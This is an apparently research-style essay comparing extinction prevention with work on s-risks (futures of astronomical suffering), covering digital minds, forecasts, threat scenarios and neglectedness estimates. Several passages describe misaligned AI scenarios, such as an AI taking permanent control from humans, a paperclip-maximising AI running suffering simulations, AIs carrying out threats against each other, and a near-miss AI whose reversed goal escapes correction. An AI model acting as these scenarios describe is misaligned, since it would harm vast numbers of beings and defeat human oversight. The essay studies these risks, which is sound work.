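Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful agents to have good lives, because such agents can look after themselves and gain from cooperating. A civilisation that survives long enough to settle space has probably learned to coordinate. DiGiovanni points out that game theory offers several explanations of why rational parties can miss out on huge gains from trade, and that this could happen between advanced AI systems. Classical utilitarians also have to take this seriously, since conflict could harm large numbers of beings under any ethical view.

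### Digital minds

Powerful agents may be a small minority of future sentient beings. They could create sentient digital minds to control robots, serve as subjects in simulated experiments, or provide entertainment, and these minds could vastly outnumber them. If the creators don't care about these minds, the minds' welfare will depend on whatever happens to be efficient.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that nobody knows whether this default would be good or bad. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because one serious injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single meal can increase it. Designed minds wouldn't have evolved under that pressure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think that even a little concern about suffering would greatly reduce it, since it should be possible to avoid most of the suffering while keeping most of the productivity.

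A reader objected in the comments that indifference usually does harm. Farmers have bred chickens for productivity, and the birds probably have worse lives than their ancestor, the red jungle fowl. Digital minds might be so expensive to develop that their owners would reuse them in harsher conditions than they were designed for. One of the authors replied that even those conditions could be good overall, and that he knew too little about such minds to assume an average value other than zero. He added that he had never given this part of the case much weight. DiGiovanni is more pessimistic than the authors, because digital minds are even harder for humans to empathize with than animals are.

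These are factual claims, and the chickens are at least a real precedent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz remain optimistic because some future agents might create minds so that those minds can be happy. Such minds might be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing welfare than minds designed for work. If so, the happiness created by a fairly small number of altruists could outweigh the harm from a great deal of neglect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim only that the good futures will contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, not that most futures will be good.

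In reply, DiGiovanni argues, like Althaus and Gloor, that what people value is complex, whereas pain alone is enough to make a future terrible. He cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks a world of nothing but intense mindless pleasure would not be very good, whereas one of nothing but intense physical pain would be very bad. A classical utilitarian, who counts mindless pleasure in full, can reject this argument, but someone whose symmetric view includes complex goods should expect the future to hold fewer units of good.

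### Who would settle space instead

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that if another species or aliens settled space after human extinction, the resulting civilisation would be worse than ours by our standards, because our values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain. They argue that this should change pessimists' minds more than optimists'.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, another civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of arising, would produce half as much good and bad in total as humans would, and would have half the ratio of good to bad.

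| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad if humans settle space | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Good and bad if others settle it | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.3 and 1.2 |
| Expected value of human extinction | 0 | −0.45 |
| Gain from preventing extinction | 1 | −0.55 |

The optimist has no reason to change her estimate. The pessimist first thought that preventing extinction would do one unit of harm. He now thinks it would do about half as much, but he still opposes it. According to DiGiovanni, his verdict would reverse only if another civilisation's settlement of space would be more than 1/p times as bad as ours, where p is the probability that such a civilisation would arise. In the table, its settlement would have to be more than twice as bad as ours, but it is slightly less bad. DiGiovanni adds that a later civilisation, perhaps arising after millions or billions of years, would reach less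 of the universe and so have less room to do harm.

Extinction caused by a misaligned AI is a special case because the AI could start settling space almost at once. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a future based on human values would be better on nearly all moral views. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Even if he is right, a classical utilitarian would also have to consider how much happiness the AI would fail to create.

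Humans who survive might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about. They assume that altruists would in that case spend a quarter of their resources on reducing the harm they found. They also assume that future agents will spend forty times as much on altruism as on its opposite. For every 100 units of these resources, survival would then relieve about 5 units of disvalue and create 2.5. DiGiovanni would set the ratio no higher than ten, and at ten survival would relieve 4.5 units and create 10.

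This changes the answer for someone who cares only about suffering, but it matters much less to a classical utilitarian. If altruists can do as much good by creating happiness as by relieving suffering, she values both equally. Even if creating happiness did only a tenth as much good, altruists would still use far more resources than the people doing harm.

### Side effects of preventing extinction

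Most efforts to prevent extinction also have other effects. Pandemics and nuclear wars are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz fear that the survivors of such a catastrophe would have worse values or develop AI in an arms race. They estimate very roughly that preventing these catastrophes adds half as much long-term value as avoiding extinction. They also expect that much of the work to prevent extinction would promote peace and international cooperation.

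DiGiovanni mostly accepts that cooperation is good, but he doubts that this makes extinction prevention a priority. Somebody who wants more cooperation could promote it directly, as many proposals for reducing s-risks do. His objection is a factual one about how the projects compare, not about the value of survival. Lukas Gloor, who has written about priorities for suffering-focused views, thinks that large biological or nuclear catastrophes are at least 80 per cent likely only to delay the settlement of space. If so, preventing them would more often affect how good the long-term future is than whether there is one.

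### Leaving the decision to our descendants

According to the option value argument, someone who can't tell whether humanity's survival is good might still want to prevent extinction, because our descendants will know more than we do. If they find that settling space would be bad, they can stay on Earth, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make that choice.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option has some value, but not much. Our descendants would need better values or a better understanding than ours, and the will to act on them despite strong economic incentives to expand. They would also have to coordinate well enough to keep any single group from expanding on its own. In one of their models, where the 90 per cent confidence interval for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9, the option is worth 0.07. That is small compared with the range, but would not be small compared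 with an average close to zero.

They illustrate the weakness of the argument with an example. Suppose you don't know whether reflection would lead you to a suffering-focused view or a balanced one, or whether the future will belong to indifferent agents or to good ones who share your reflected values. On the suffering-focused view, settling space is worth −100 under indifferent agents and −10 under good ones. On the balanced view, the values are −5 and +100. The option not to settle space changes only the −10, which becomes 0 because good agents would stay at home if they discovered that the suffering-focused view is right. If the four cases are equally likely, the average rises from −3.75 to −1.25, but the worst case is still −100.

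A convinced classical utilitarian would consider only −5 and +100, and the option changes neither. The option could still help her if our descendants discovered, for example, that most of the digital minds they planned to create would suffer.

Gloor made a similar reply in 2018, which *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes. He argued that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures. He expects most suffering to come from futures in which something goes irreversibly wrong before such people can gain control. The option is therefore useful mainly in the futures that are least at risk. Gloor was writing for people who are torn between suffering-focused and other views, but his premise about who controls the worst futures is an empirical claim, so it also limits how much a classical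 utilitarian can expect from the option.

He still says option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", partly because our descendants may learn things that change how we should think about these risks, and partly because some risk would remain for them to reduce even after long reflection. Rozendal (2019) is more skeptical and calls option value neither clearly positive nor big in a philosophy master's thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*.

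Humanity could also lose the option without going extinct. DiGiovanni notes in his guide to s-risks that if people settled distant stars before they had reflected together, the distances could make it very hard to coordinate afterwards. An AI that permanently took control from humans would also end the option, even if it left them alive. So wanting to keep options open is a reason to prevent these outcomes as well as extinction.

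### How confident people are

Pilz and colleagues committed themselves to criticising the claim that preventing extinction has positive expected value before they had done much research. Even so, most of them thought the claim more likely true than false. One author put the probability that it is true at 85 per cent, and Hasan Asim put it at 50 per cent. Another author gave 95 per cent for preventing extinction from AI and 75 per cent for other causes. Only Jac Liew, who gave 55 per cent, explicitly assumed classical utilitarianism.

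Aaron Bergman thought it 30 per cent likely that pressing a button that only lowered extinction risk would have positive expected value, but 75 per cent likely that real efforts to lower that risk, taken together, do. Much of the difference came from work on AI alignment, which he expects to reduce s-risks too. Because Bergman had also argued that no amount of happiness can outweigh some forms of suffering, a classical utilitarian can discount part of his doubt about the button. The authors say they began with little background knowledge, so their numbers are best read as the impressions of careful newcomers.

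Jacy Reese Anthis made another case for doubt in 2022. A reader of a later post by Gloor cited it along with DiGiovanni's critique, and claimed that even on classical utilitarianism, the future is more likely than people appreciate to be negative, or at least not very positive. This claim is empirical, since it holds the ethical view fixed. Gloor disagreed with at least part of it. He thought that if the wisest people in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) studied the question for a year, there was a less than 10 per cent chance they would find the future negative in expectation for symmetric or nearly symmetric classical utilitarianism.

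Gloor's estimate does not mean that the future has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. He also said that he did not expect the median future to be great, which is consistent with his estimate if a few wonderful futures hold most of the value. Elsewhere he guessed that people should switch from pursuing good futures to preventing bad ones at an N-ratio of very roughly 100 between extreme suffering and extreme happiness. Classical utilitarians would be far from that threshold, though he warned against taking such numbers too seriously. In *Discussion Thread*, part of a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, one participant judged the value of the future positive, "but not robustly so".

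People who agree that humanity's survival is probably good can still assign it very different expected values. Suppose survival is worth 0.49 if the optimists are right, as in the four-future model's hopeful forecast, and −0.49 if they are wrong. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in the optimists should value survival at about 0.39, a fifth less than if she were certain. Someone who is 55 per cent confident should value it at only 0.049, a tenth of the original figure, and so has far less reason to make it her priority.

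The effect of such doubts on the case for s-risk work depends on their source. If a classical utilitarian decides that bad futures are more likely than she thought, s-risk work has more to prevent. If she only decides that wonderful futures are rarer, s-risk work has slightly less to gain, because a future rescued from disaster is less likely to turn out wonderful. On the hopeful forecast, lowering the chance of a vast good future to 0.05 means that more is at stake in bad futures than in extinction, as noted earlier, but the total at stake in bad futures still falls from 0.0135 to about 0.0095. To be the priority, s-risk work would also have to do more good than every other use of the same money, which requires finding projects that lower the risk.

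## How likely futures worse than extinction are

How much s-risk work can prevent depends partly on how likely the worst futures are. On the four-future model's hopeful forecast, if futures worse than extinction are about a third as likely as extinction, a classical utilitarian has as much to gain from eliminating them as from eliminating extinction. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the break-even chance of these worse futures is about 3 per cent. Two published judgements seem to fall on opposite sides of that threshold, though neither includes a probability.

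### Two judgements, two definitions

In his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. He reasoned that they require only sentient machines, which could have experiences such as pain, and superintelligent AI, which would put technologies such as space settlement within reach. He noted that most current philosophical theories of mind allow for sentient machines, and that people who worry about extinction from AI already take superintelligence seriously. He put the burden of proof on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks. He had at first found the idea absurd, but he distrusted that reaction because people tend to underestimate the probability of events when they can't recall an example.

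80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, which is part of its stated reason for focusing more on extinction. It adds that this is hard to know because so few people have studied s-risks. The guess dates from September 2022, and the organisation's s-risk archive lists no newer profile of the problem.

Both judgements could be true, because Daniel was talking about severe suffering on a cosmic scale and 80,000 Hours about futures that are bad on balance. On the hopeful forecast, extinction has a probability of 10 per cent, a vast good future 45 per cent and a vast bad one 0.9 per cent. If one in five of the vast good futures also contains severe suffering on a cosmic scale, the probability of an s-risk is 9.9 per cent, almost the same as that of extinction, while a future worse than extinction is only about one-eleventh as likely as extinction.

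Some s-risk researchers agree with 80,000 Hours about the narrower category of the worst s-risks. DiGiovanni, whose guide the Center on Long-Term Risk also published, concedes that these seem much less likely than human extinction. He says this limits the value of preventing them for anyone who expects the future to be very good.

But the definitions don't explain the whole gap. One of Daniel's examples is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which creates suffering minds because they are useful. Such a future might contain no happiness to make up for the suffering, in which case it would be worse than extinction on a symmetric view too. If most AIs that wiped out humanity went on to do this, futures worse than extinction would be nearly as likely as extinction from AI.

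Daniel's point about shared technologies doesn't show that futures worse than extinction would be as likely as extinction. Extinction from AI requires a powerful AI with the wrong goals. For an AI takeover to be worse than extinction, the AI must also create sentient minds, and those minds must have lives that are bad on balance. If each of these two extra conditions has an even chance of holding, this outcome is a quarter as likely as an AI takeover. If each has a one-in-ten chance, it is a hundredth as likely. Futures that humans control could also turn out worse than extinction, which would raise either estimate.

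Estimates are easier to find for extinction than for worse futures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. These figures combine extinction with disempowerment, and a world where humans have lost power could be wonderful, terrible or empty of sentient life.

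When a reader asked Lukas Gloor whether anyone had tried to assign probabilities to the s-risk scenarios he had mapped, he replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had done so in a principled way. He also thought that disagreements about priorities rarely depend on these probabilities, because strongly suffering-focused people would act on quite low ones, whereas people with symmetric views would need quite high ones. But a classical utilitarian whose guess is near a third of the probability of extinction does need to know whether the true value is above or below that threshold.

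### The argument from intentions

In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that the best possible future, which he calls "eutopia", is much more likely than the worst, "anti-eutopia". He reasons that people sometimes do good things just because they are good, but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities have usually been a means to something else or a side effect, and sadists may be partly trying to keep power or show status. A technologically advanced civilisation would therefore contain many people trying to create something like eutopia and hardly anyone trying to create anti-eutopia. MacAskill thinks this gives us some reason to expect the future to be good on average.

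Gloor accepts much of this even though he gives priority to preventing suffering. He thinks very good outcomes are much more likely than very bad ones, because a future civilisation would want to bring about the good ones, whereas a very bad outcome requires things to go wrong in very specific ways. He finds it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad outcomes as about equally likely.

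The argument compares how likely the best and worst futures are, but a classical utilitarian also needs to know how good and how bad they would be. MacAskill concedes that the worst experiences are more intense than the best ones, and that the worst possible world is therefore much worse than the best is good. If it were ten times as bad, the best world would have to be more than ten times as likely for the two possibilities to have a positive combined expected value. MacAskill judges that the difference in likelihood matters more than the difference in value.

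In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), the Oxford philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu accept the claim about motives but reject the optimism. They first point out that comparing the two extremes leaves out the futures between them. Eutopia could be much more likely than anti-eutopia even if some less extreme bad future were the most likely of all.

Persson and Savulescu's main objection is that causing harm is easier than doing good. A living body or an ecosystem works only if many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people on any given day, but hardly anyone could save as many. Technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no device that does a comparable amount of good. Since people also favour themselves and those close to them, they will often harm others as a means to their ends or as a side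 effect. If there are more ways for things to go badly than well, accidents will usually make things worse. Persson and Savulescu conclude that a hellish future, unlike a paradise, could come about by mistake.

On a symmetric view, this objection gives more reason to worry about extinction and collapse than about futures worse than extinction. The driver who kills a crowd destroys much future happiness, but the dead do not go on suffering. If a civilisation breaks down completely, its value falls towards zero. Its value can fall far below zero only if it keeps enormous numbers of miserable minds running, which takes energy and working machinery. Factory farming is a better precedent than the car because it is a well-functioning system that keeps its victims alive for as long as they are profitable.

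The premise that almost nobody wants terrible outcomes is also open to doubt. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so the few people who want to cause suffering may be unusually eager and able to gain power. Retribution is a much more common motive. Many people believe that those who break important moral rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and DiGiovanni expects such values to last unless somebody argues against them. A vengeful ruler with advanced technology could punish people on a vast scale. But on a symmetric view, the future as a whole would be worse than extinction only if the suffering of those he punished exceeded the happiness of everyone else.

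Good intentions may also achieve less than MacAskill's argument suggests. If only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, people could try to reach eutopia and still fall far short of it.

### Sentient workers and simulations

MacAskill's argument is weakest against suffering that nobody intends. Daniel suggests that an AI might create "worker" programs that learn from pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. DiGiovanni compares such workers to slaves, whose owners mostly did not want them to suffer but did not care enough to prevent it. He adds that nobody knows how hard it would be to design sentient workers that suffer little or not at all. This kind of s-risk is unlikely if such workers are easy to design, but if they are expensive, some owners won't pay for them.

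If a civilisation also contains happy citizens, whether its future is worse than extinction depends on how many there are and how happy they are. Suppose it has a hundred workers for every citizen, and each worker's life is worth −1. If each citizen's life is worth +50, the total is −50 per citizen, and the future is worse than extinction. If each citizen's life is worth +200, the total is +100 per citizen, so the workers' suffering halves the value of the future without making it negative.

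If an AI has replaced humanity, there may be no citizens, in which case whether the future is better or worse than nothing depends only on the workers' average welfare. Daniel's hot plate example doesn't show that this average would be negative. Someone who has learned to avoid hot plates seldom burns herself, so a competent worker might rarely feel pain, and it might also feel pleasure when it succeeds.

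An AI that wanted paperclips might run simulations to learn about manufacturing, or to estimate how likely it was to meet aliens who would interfere. DiGiovanni thinks many kinds of civilisations would want detailed simulations to help them plan. A sufficiently detailed simulation of evolution might contain generations of animals that really suffer, and removing the suffering would take effort and make the simulation less accurate. An accurate simulation would reproduce the mixture of good and bad in wild animals' lives, so whether the simulated lives would be bad on balance depends on whether wild animals' lives are.

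For a classical utilitarian, it also matters how far below zero such a future would fall. An AI might use a thousandth of its resources for miserable simulations and the rest for machinery that feels nothing. That future would be worse than extinction, and the suffering could easily be astronomical. If a future that devotes nearly everything to miserable minds has a value of −1, this one has a value of about −0.001, so a 30 per cent chance of it is less bad than a 0.1 per cent chance of the other. Someone who counts every future below zero as a vast bad future will greatly overestimate how much is at stake.

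### Minds that can't report distress

Daniel also worries that the first sentient machines may be "voiceless", meaning unable to communicate in written language. People might create large numbers of them and make them suffer without noticing.

A lack of language would remove one way of discovering these minds' suffering, so bad conditions could last longer, but it would not cause the suffering. Their owners might equally fail to notice that they were happy. Unlike an AI that has taken control, careless owners can still learn from other evidence, such as a better scientific theory of consciousness. For these minds to make the whole long-term future worse than extinction, the mistake would have to last a very long time, and the minds would have to be miserable and numerous enough to outweigh everyone else. On a symmetric view, a first generation of neglected machines would more likely be a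 terrible episode in a future that could still be good.

### Conflict, threats and near misses

Daniel retells a story from the television series *Black Mirror* to show how suffering can be a tool. Greta is a copy of a human mind, and her owners want her to run their home. When she refuses, a technician called Matt speeds up her experience of time so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this only to make her obey, not because he values her suffering.

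Powerful AIs might treat each other, or beings that the other side cares about, in the same way. DiGiovanni notes that both sides would have a reason to avoid this, since carrying out a threat leaves everyone worse off than a compromise would. But, as noted earlier, rational parties can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

Unlike someone who owns workers or runs simulations, someone who threatens an altruist has a reason to make the threatened outcome as bad as possible by the altruist's own standards. A worker's suffering is a by-product, which its owner might well reduce if that took few resources. A conflict could therefore produce something close to the worst possible future even if nobody wanted it for its own sake. The whole future would be worse than extinction only if the parties used a large share of all resources to carry out such threats. A few threats carried out among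 many peaceful bargains would be s-risks within a future that is good overall.

An extreme outcome could also occur without malice through a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that causes great harm. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a randomly wrong goal would probably be indifferent to it. But if developers had almost succeeded in teaching an AI to reduce suffering, its goals would already involve suffering, and a single error might make it increase suffering instead. DiGiovanni cites a harmless example from OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them.

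If an AI with such a reversed goal took control of everything, the future would be worse than extinction on any symmetric view that counts suffering. This is a counterexample to the idea that anti-eutopia requires somebody to want it, because the AI's designers would have wanted the opposite. But it fits Gloor's description of an outcome that would happen only if things went wrong in a very specific way. The developers would have to get nearly everything right, make one particular kind of mistake, and fail to notice or correct it before the AI became too powerful to stop.

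### Forecasts about digital minds

Nearly all of these scenarios require machines that can suffer. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people when such machines might exist and what their lives might be like (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. A digital mind meant any computer system capable of subjective experience, but participants had to ignore those with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human.

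The median participant thought digital minds were 90 per cent likely to be possible in principle and 73 per cent likely to exist at some point. The median probability that someone would create one by 2030 was 20 per cent, rising to 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Some participants lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might happen first.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The differences between groups offer some support for this. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50 per cent among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, but only 15 per cent among the seven forecasters. However, *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a larger survey, of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, that found medians of 25 to 30 per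 cent for AI with subjective experience by 2034. The specialists' forecasts are roughly consistent with those.

The number of digital minds could grow quickly once the first one exists. Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and, within ten, that of a trillion, which is more than a hundred times the present human population. One argument for such fast growth was that whoever has enough computing power to train a digital mind can immediately run many copies of it. A minority expected growth to take centuries or longer, which raised the mean for a trillion to about 500 years. *Digital Minds* also mentions the possibility that a single mind could fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours.

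Welfare capacity covers happiness as well as suffering, so these figures make vast good futures more plausible along with vast bad ones. Participants also rated the net welfare they expected digital minds to have ten years after the first one appears, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral. The 52 answers had a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4, and 20 per cent of respondents expected negative net welfare. Optimists thought developers might design the minds to be happy, perhaps because happy ones would work better. Pessimists mentioned painful training, tedious work and owners who treat the minds as tools.

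This 20 per cent is a share of participants, each of whom gave an overall expectation, not the probability that things will go badly. Multiplying it by the 40 per cent chance of digital minds by 2040 therefore doesn't give an 8 per cent chance of a future full of digital misery. The question also covered only the first decade and left out humans and animals. Even so, a group that takes digital suffering unusually seriously leaned slightly towards expecting more happiness than suffering, which counts against the view that misery is the default.

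Other answers support Daniel's concern about voiceless minds. The median participant expected only 10 per cent of digital minds to have the job of talking with people, and 11.5 per cent of all digital minds to consistently and falsely deny having experiences. Developers already train chatbots not to claim consciousness, and some minds may never get the chance to report how they feel. Participants also expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can benefit or suffer, with a median answer of 2 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant an accurate estimate.

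More recent work has not settled whether existing AI systems are conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combined evidence under different views of consciousness and found that it strongly favoured consciousness in chickens and counted against it in large language models, though not decisively. Some developers have started to take precautions anyway. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic included a welfare assessment in the documentation for its model Opus 4 and lets some models end persistently abusive conversations. These measures are weak evidence against complete indifference, but they cost so little that they don't show what a company would do if preventing suffering made its systems much more expensive to run.

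### Pascal's wager

A sceptic might say that s-risks matter only to someone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm. Blaise Pascal argued for believing in God in this way, since even a small chance of an infinite reward seems to outweigh any finite loss. The Center for Reducing Suffering illustrates the problem with a stranger who asks for 100 dollars and promises to return an infinite sum tomorrow. Anyone who gives his promise a probability above zero, and judges the offer only by multiplying that probability by the sum, should pay him.

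Some people who take s-risks seriously reason from tiny probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes one who put the chance that we will develop AI capable of suffering at 0.0001 per cent, but added that if we do, we might instantly cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming so far. The median participant in the survey by Caviola and Saad thought digital minds 73 per cent likely to exist at some point, which is 730,000 times as high. The wager is a fair comparison for someone who accepts the expert's estimate, but much less so for someone who accepts the survey's median.

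Daniel rejects the comparison because Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, which gives no grounds for thinking one kind of hell more probable than another. He says worries about s-risks rest on our best scientific theories and extensive knowledge of how the world works. This is a good answer to the charge that the scenarios are arbitrary, but it does not show how probable they are. Daniel claims only that such reasoning could in principle justify a probability that is not negligibly small.

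The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks are too likely to be dismissed under a rule that lets people ignore extremely small probabilities. One reason is that astronomical suffering could come about in many separate ways. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, humanity could still spread factory farming through space. The Center also points out that cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before, and that better technology and a larger population would let them cause more.

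Having many routes helps only if some of them are reasonably likely. Ten independent routes with a probability of one in a thousand each give a total of about 1 per cent, which few people would ignore. If each had a probability of one in a billion, the total would be only one in a hundred million. Many of the routes also depend on the same things, such as sentient machines or space settlement, so the total is lower than it would be if they were independent. The Center's argument is about s-risks in general, so a classical utilitarian would have to leave out every route that usually leads to suffering inside a good future, and consider that technology and population growth also multiply happiness.

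Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally has a further reason not to rely on tiny probabilities, since she must treat small chances of vast happiness the same way. If she worries about a one-in-a-billion chance of a miserable future a billion times as large as any she has considered, she must also count the chance of an equally large happy one. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out. If the argument from intentions holds for extreme futures, the happy one is more likely, and multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes will lead her to pursue the best futures before she tries to prevent the worst.

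Ignoring small probabilities could weaken the case for prioritizing s-risks. Suppose someone ignores anything less likely than one in a thousand, and gives the best kind of future a probability of one in a hundred and the worst kind one in ten thousand. They would then count the best futures in full and leave out the worst, even if they thought the worst were fifty times as bad as the best are good. Symmetric views therefore support prioritizing s-risks much more easily if futures worse than extinction have a probability of a few per cent than if the case depends on extremely unlikely ones.

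## What the small number of people working on the problem implies

On the hopeful forecast, eliminating the risk of extinction would do about 3.6 times as much good as eliminating futures worse than extinction. Nobody can eliminate either, so someone choosing a career or a charity needs to know how much one more worker would achieve. If far fewer people work on s-risks, one more worker might do more good there even though less is at stake.

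### Why one more worker can achieve more in a small field

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one more worker does into three factors. Scale is how good it would be to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness determines how much one more worker enlarges the field in percentage terms, which is 2 per cent for a field of 50 people and 0.1 per cent for a field of 1,000.

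80,000 Hours defines the factors so that multiplying them always gives the good done per extra worker. By this measure, small fields are better only if tractability doesn't fall along with the number of workers. *Against neglectedness*, an essay by a critic of the framework, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with little justification.

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. Let U be the total at stake, s the share each doubling solves, and R the number of workers. One more worker is worth about 1.44 × U × s / R. The 1.44 comes from converting doublings into single workers and is the same for every problem, so it doesn't affect comparisons. If two problems have the same U and s, but one has a twentieth as many workers, an extra worker does 20 times as much good on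 that one.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, explains why research might follow this pattern. Suppose a field contains ten questions that each take one year of work to answer, ten that take ten years, and ten that take a hundred, and that the hard questions are no more valuable than the easy ones. The first ten answers take 10 years of work in total, the next ten take 100, and the last ten take 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore produces about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly this pattern whether researchers pick the best questions first or work on all of them at once, but not if one discovery is far more valuable than any other.

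Some evidence is consistent with diminishing returns to research. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady pace while the resources for science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt notes that the same is roughly true of new drug approvals in the United States, though he is unsure whether the early drugs were easier to find.

### How many people there are

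In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on reducing s-risks. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, from 2026, puts the number working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. (Control means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are wrong.)

More recent figures suggest that the s-risk field is still small. The Center on Long-Term Risk, one of the two organisations that 80,000 Hours lists as key, had 17 employees in 2024 and spent £2.36 million, up from £1.72 million in 2022, according to *Center on Long-Term Risk*, its entry in the Charity Commission's register. Its *2025 Budget* comes to £1.50 million but leaves out a restricted fund, so actual spending may not have fallen that far. As of October 2026, its *Transparency* page listed no budget for that year. In its *Annual Review &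 Fundraiser 2025*, the Center sought $400,000, partly to hire three to five people in 2026.

In *Why Donate to the Center for Reducing Suffering?*, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), which had seven staff, said its usual budget was about $125,000 a year and that it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. When a reader asked how the budget could be so low, Baumann, a co-founder, replied that many of the staff worked part-time, that together they amounted to about five full-time workers, and that he didn't need a regular salary.

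These two organisations could therefore account for about half of the field. Five new people would enlarge a field of 50 by 10 per cent, while alignment and control would need 100 recruits to grow by the same proportion.

### The comparison on the hopeful forecast

Suppose that doubling the number of workers would solve the same share of either problem. One more s-risk worker would then solve 20 times as large a share of their problem as one more alignment worker would of theirs. Alignment has 3.6 times as much at stake, so the s-risk worker would do about 5.5 times as much good. The two would do equal good if s-risk work were about 18 per cent as tractable as alignment work. On the mediocre forecast, where more is at stake in bad futures than in extinction, the s-risk worker would do about 126 times as much good.

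80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must describe the same problem. Here they don't quite match, because the 1,000 people work only on AI, while the scale figure of 3.6 covers extinction from any cause. If AI accounted for three quarters of the risk of extinction, the advantage of s-risk work would rise from 5.5 to about 7.3. But alignment research may also make the future better if humanity survives, and the calculation leaves out this benefit. The head counts are also four years apart. If the s-risk field has grown to 100 people since 2022, the ratio of head counts falls from 20 to 10 and the advantage falls to 2.8.

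A difference in tractability large enough to reverse the ranking would not be unusual. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, treats a problem as typical if one doubling of effort would have a 10 per cent chance of solving it. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10 per cent chance. The post concludes that most problems worth considering lie between these extremes. A problem with 18 per cent of the typical tractability would also lie between them.

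If doubling the alignment field would remove 10 per cent of the risk of extinction, doubling the s-risk field from 50 people to 100 would have to remove at least 1.8 per cent of the risk of a future worse than extinction. On the hopeful forecast, this would lower its probability from 0.9 per cent to about 0.884 per cent. The change is small, but nobody has a good way to tell whether 50 more people could achieve it.

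### Very young fields

Logarithmic returns are a less reliable assumption for a field this small. Cotton-Barratt says the approximation can fail near the beginning and end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

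With square-root returns, doubling progress takes four times as many workers, so the value of an extra worker falls more slowly as a field grows. If both fields followed the same square-root curve, an extra person would be only about 4.5 times as useful in a field with a twentieth as many workers. S-risk work would still be ahead on the hopeful forecast, but only by a factor of 1.2.

Returns might increase at first. A commenter on the post about tractability calls logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", something to assume until you know more about the problem. In his example, the search for a COVID vaccine, doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion would have helped a great deal. He adds that early work can still be valuable if it attracts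 more work later. The value of a field of 50 people may depend more on attracting that later work than on the problems the field can solve alone.

### Work that people do for other reasons

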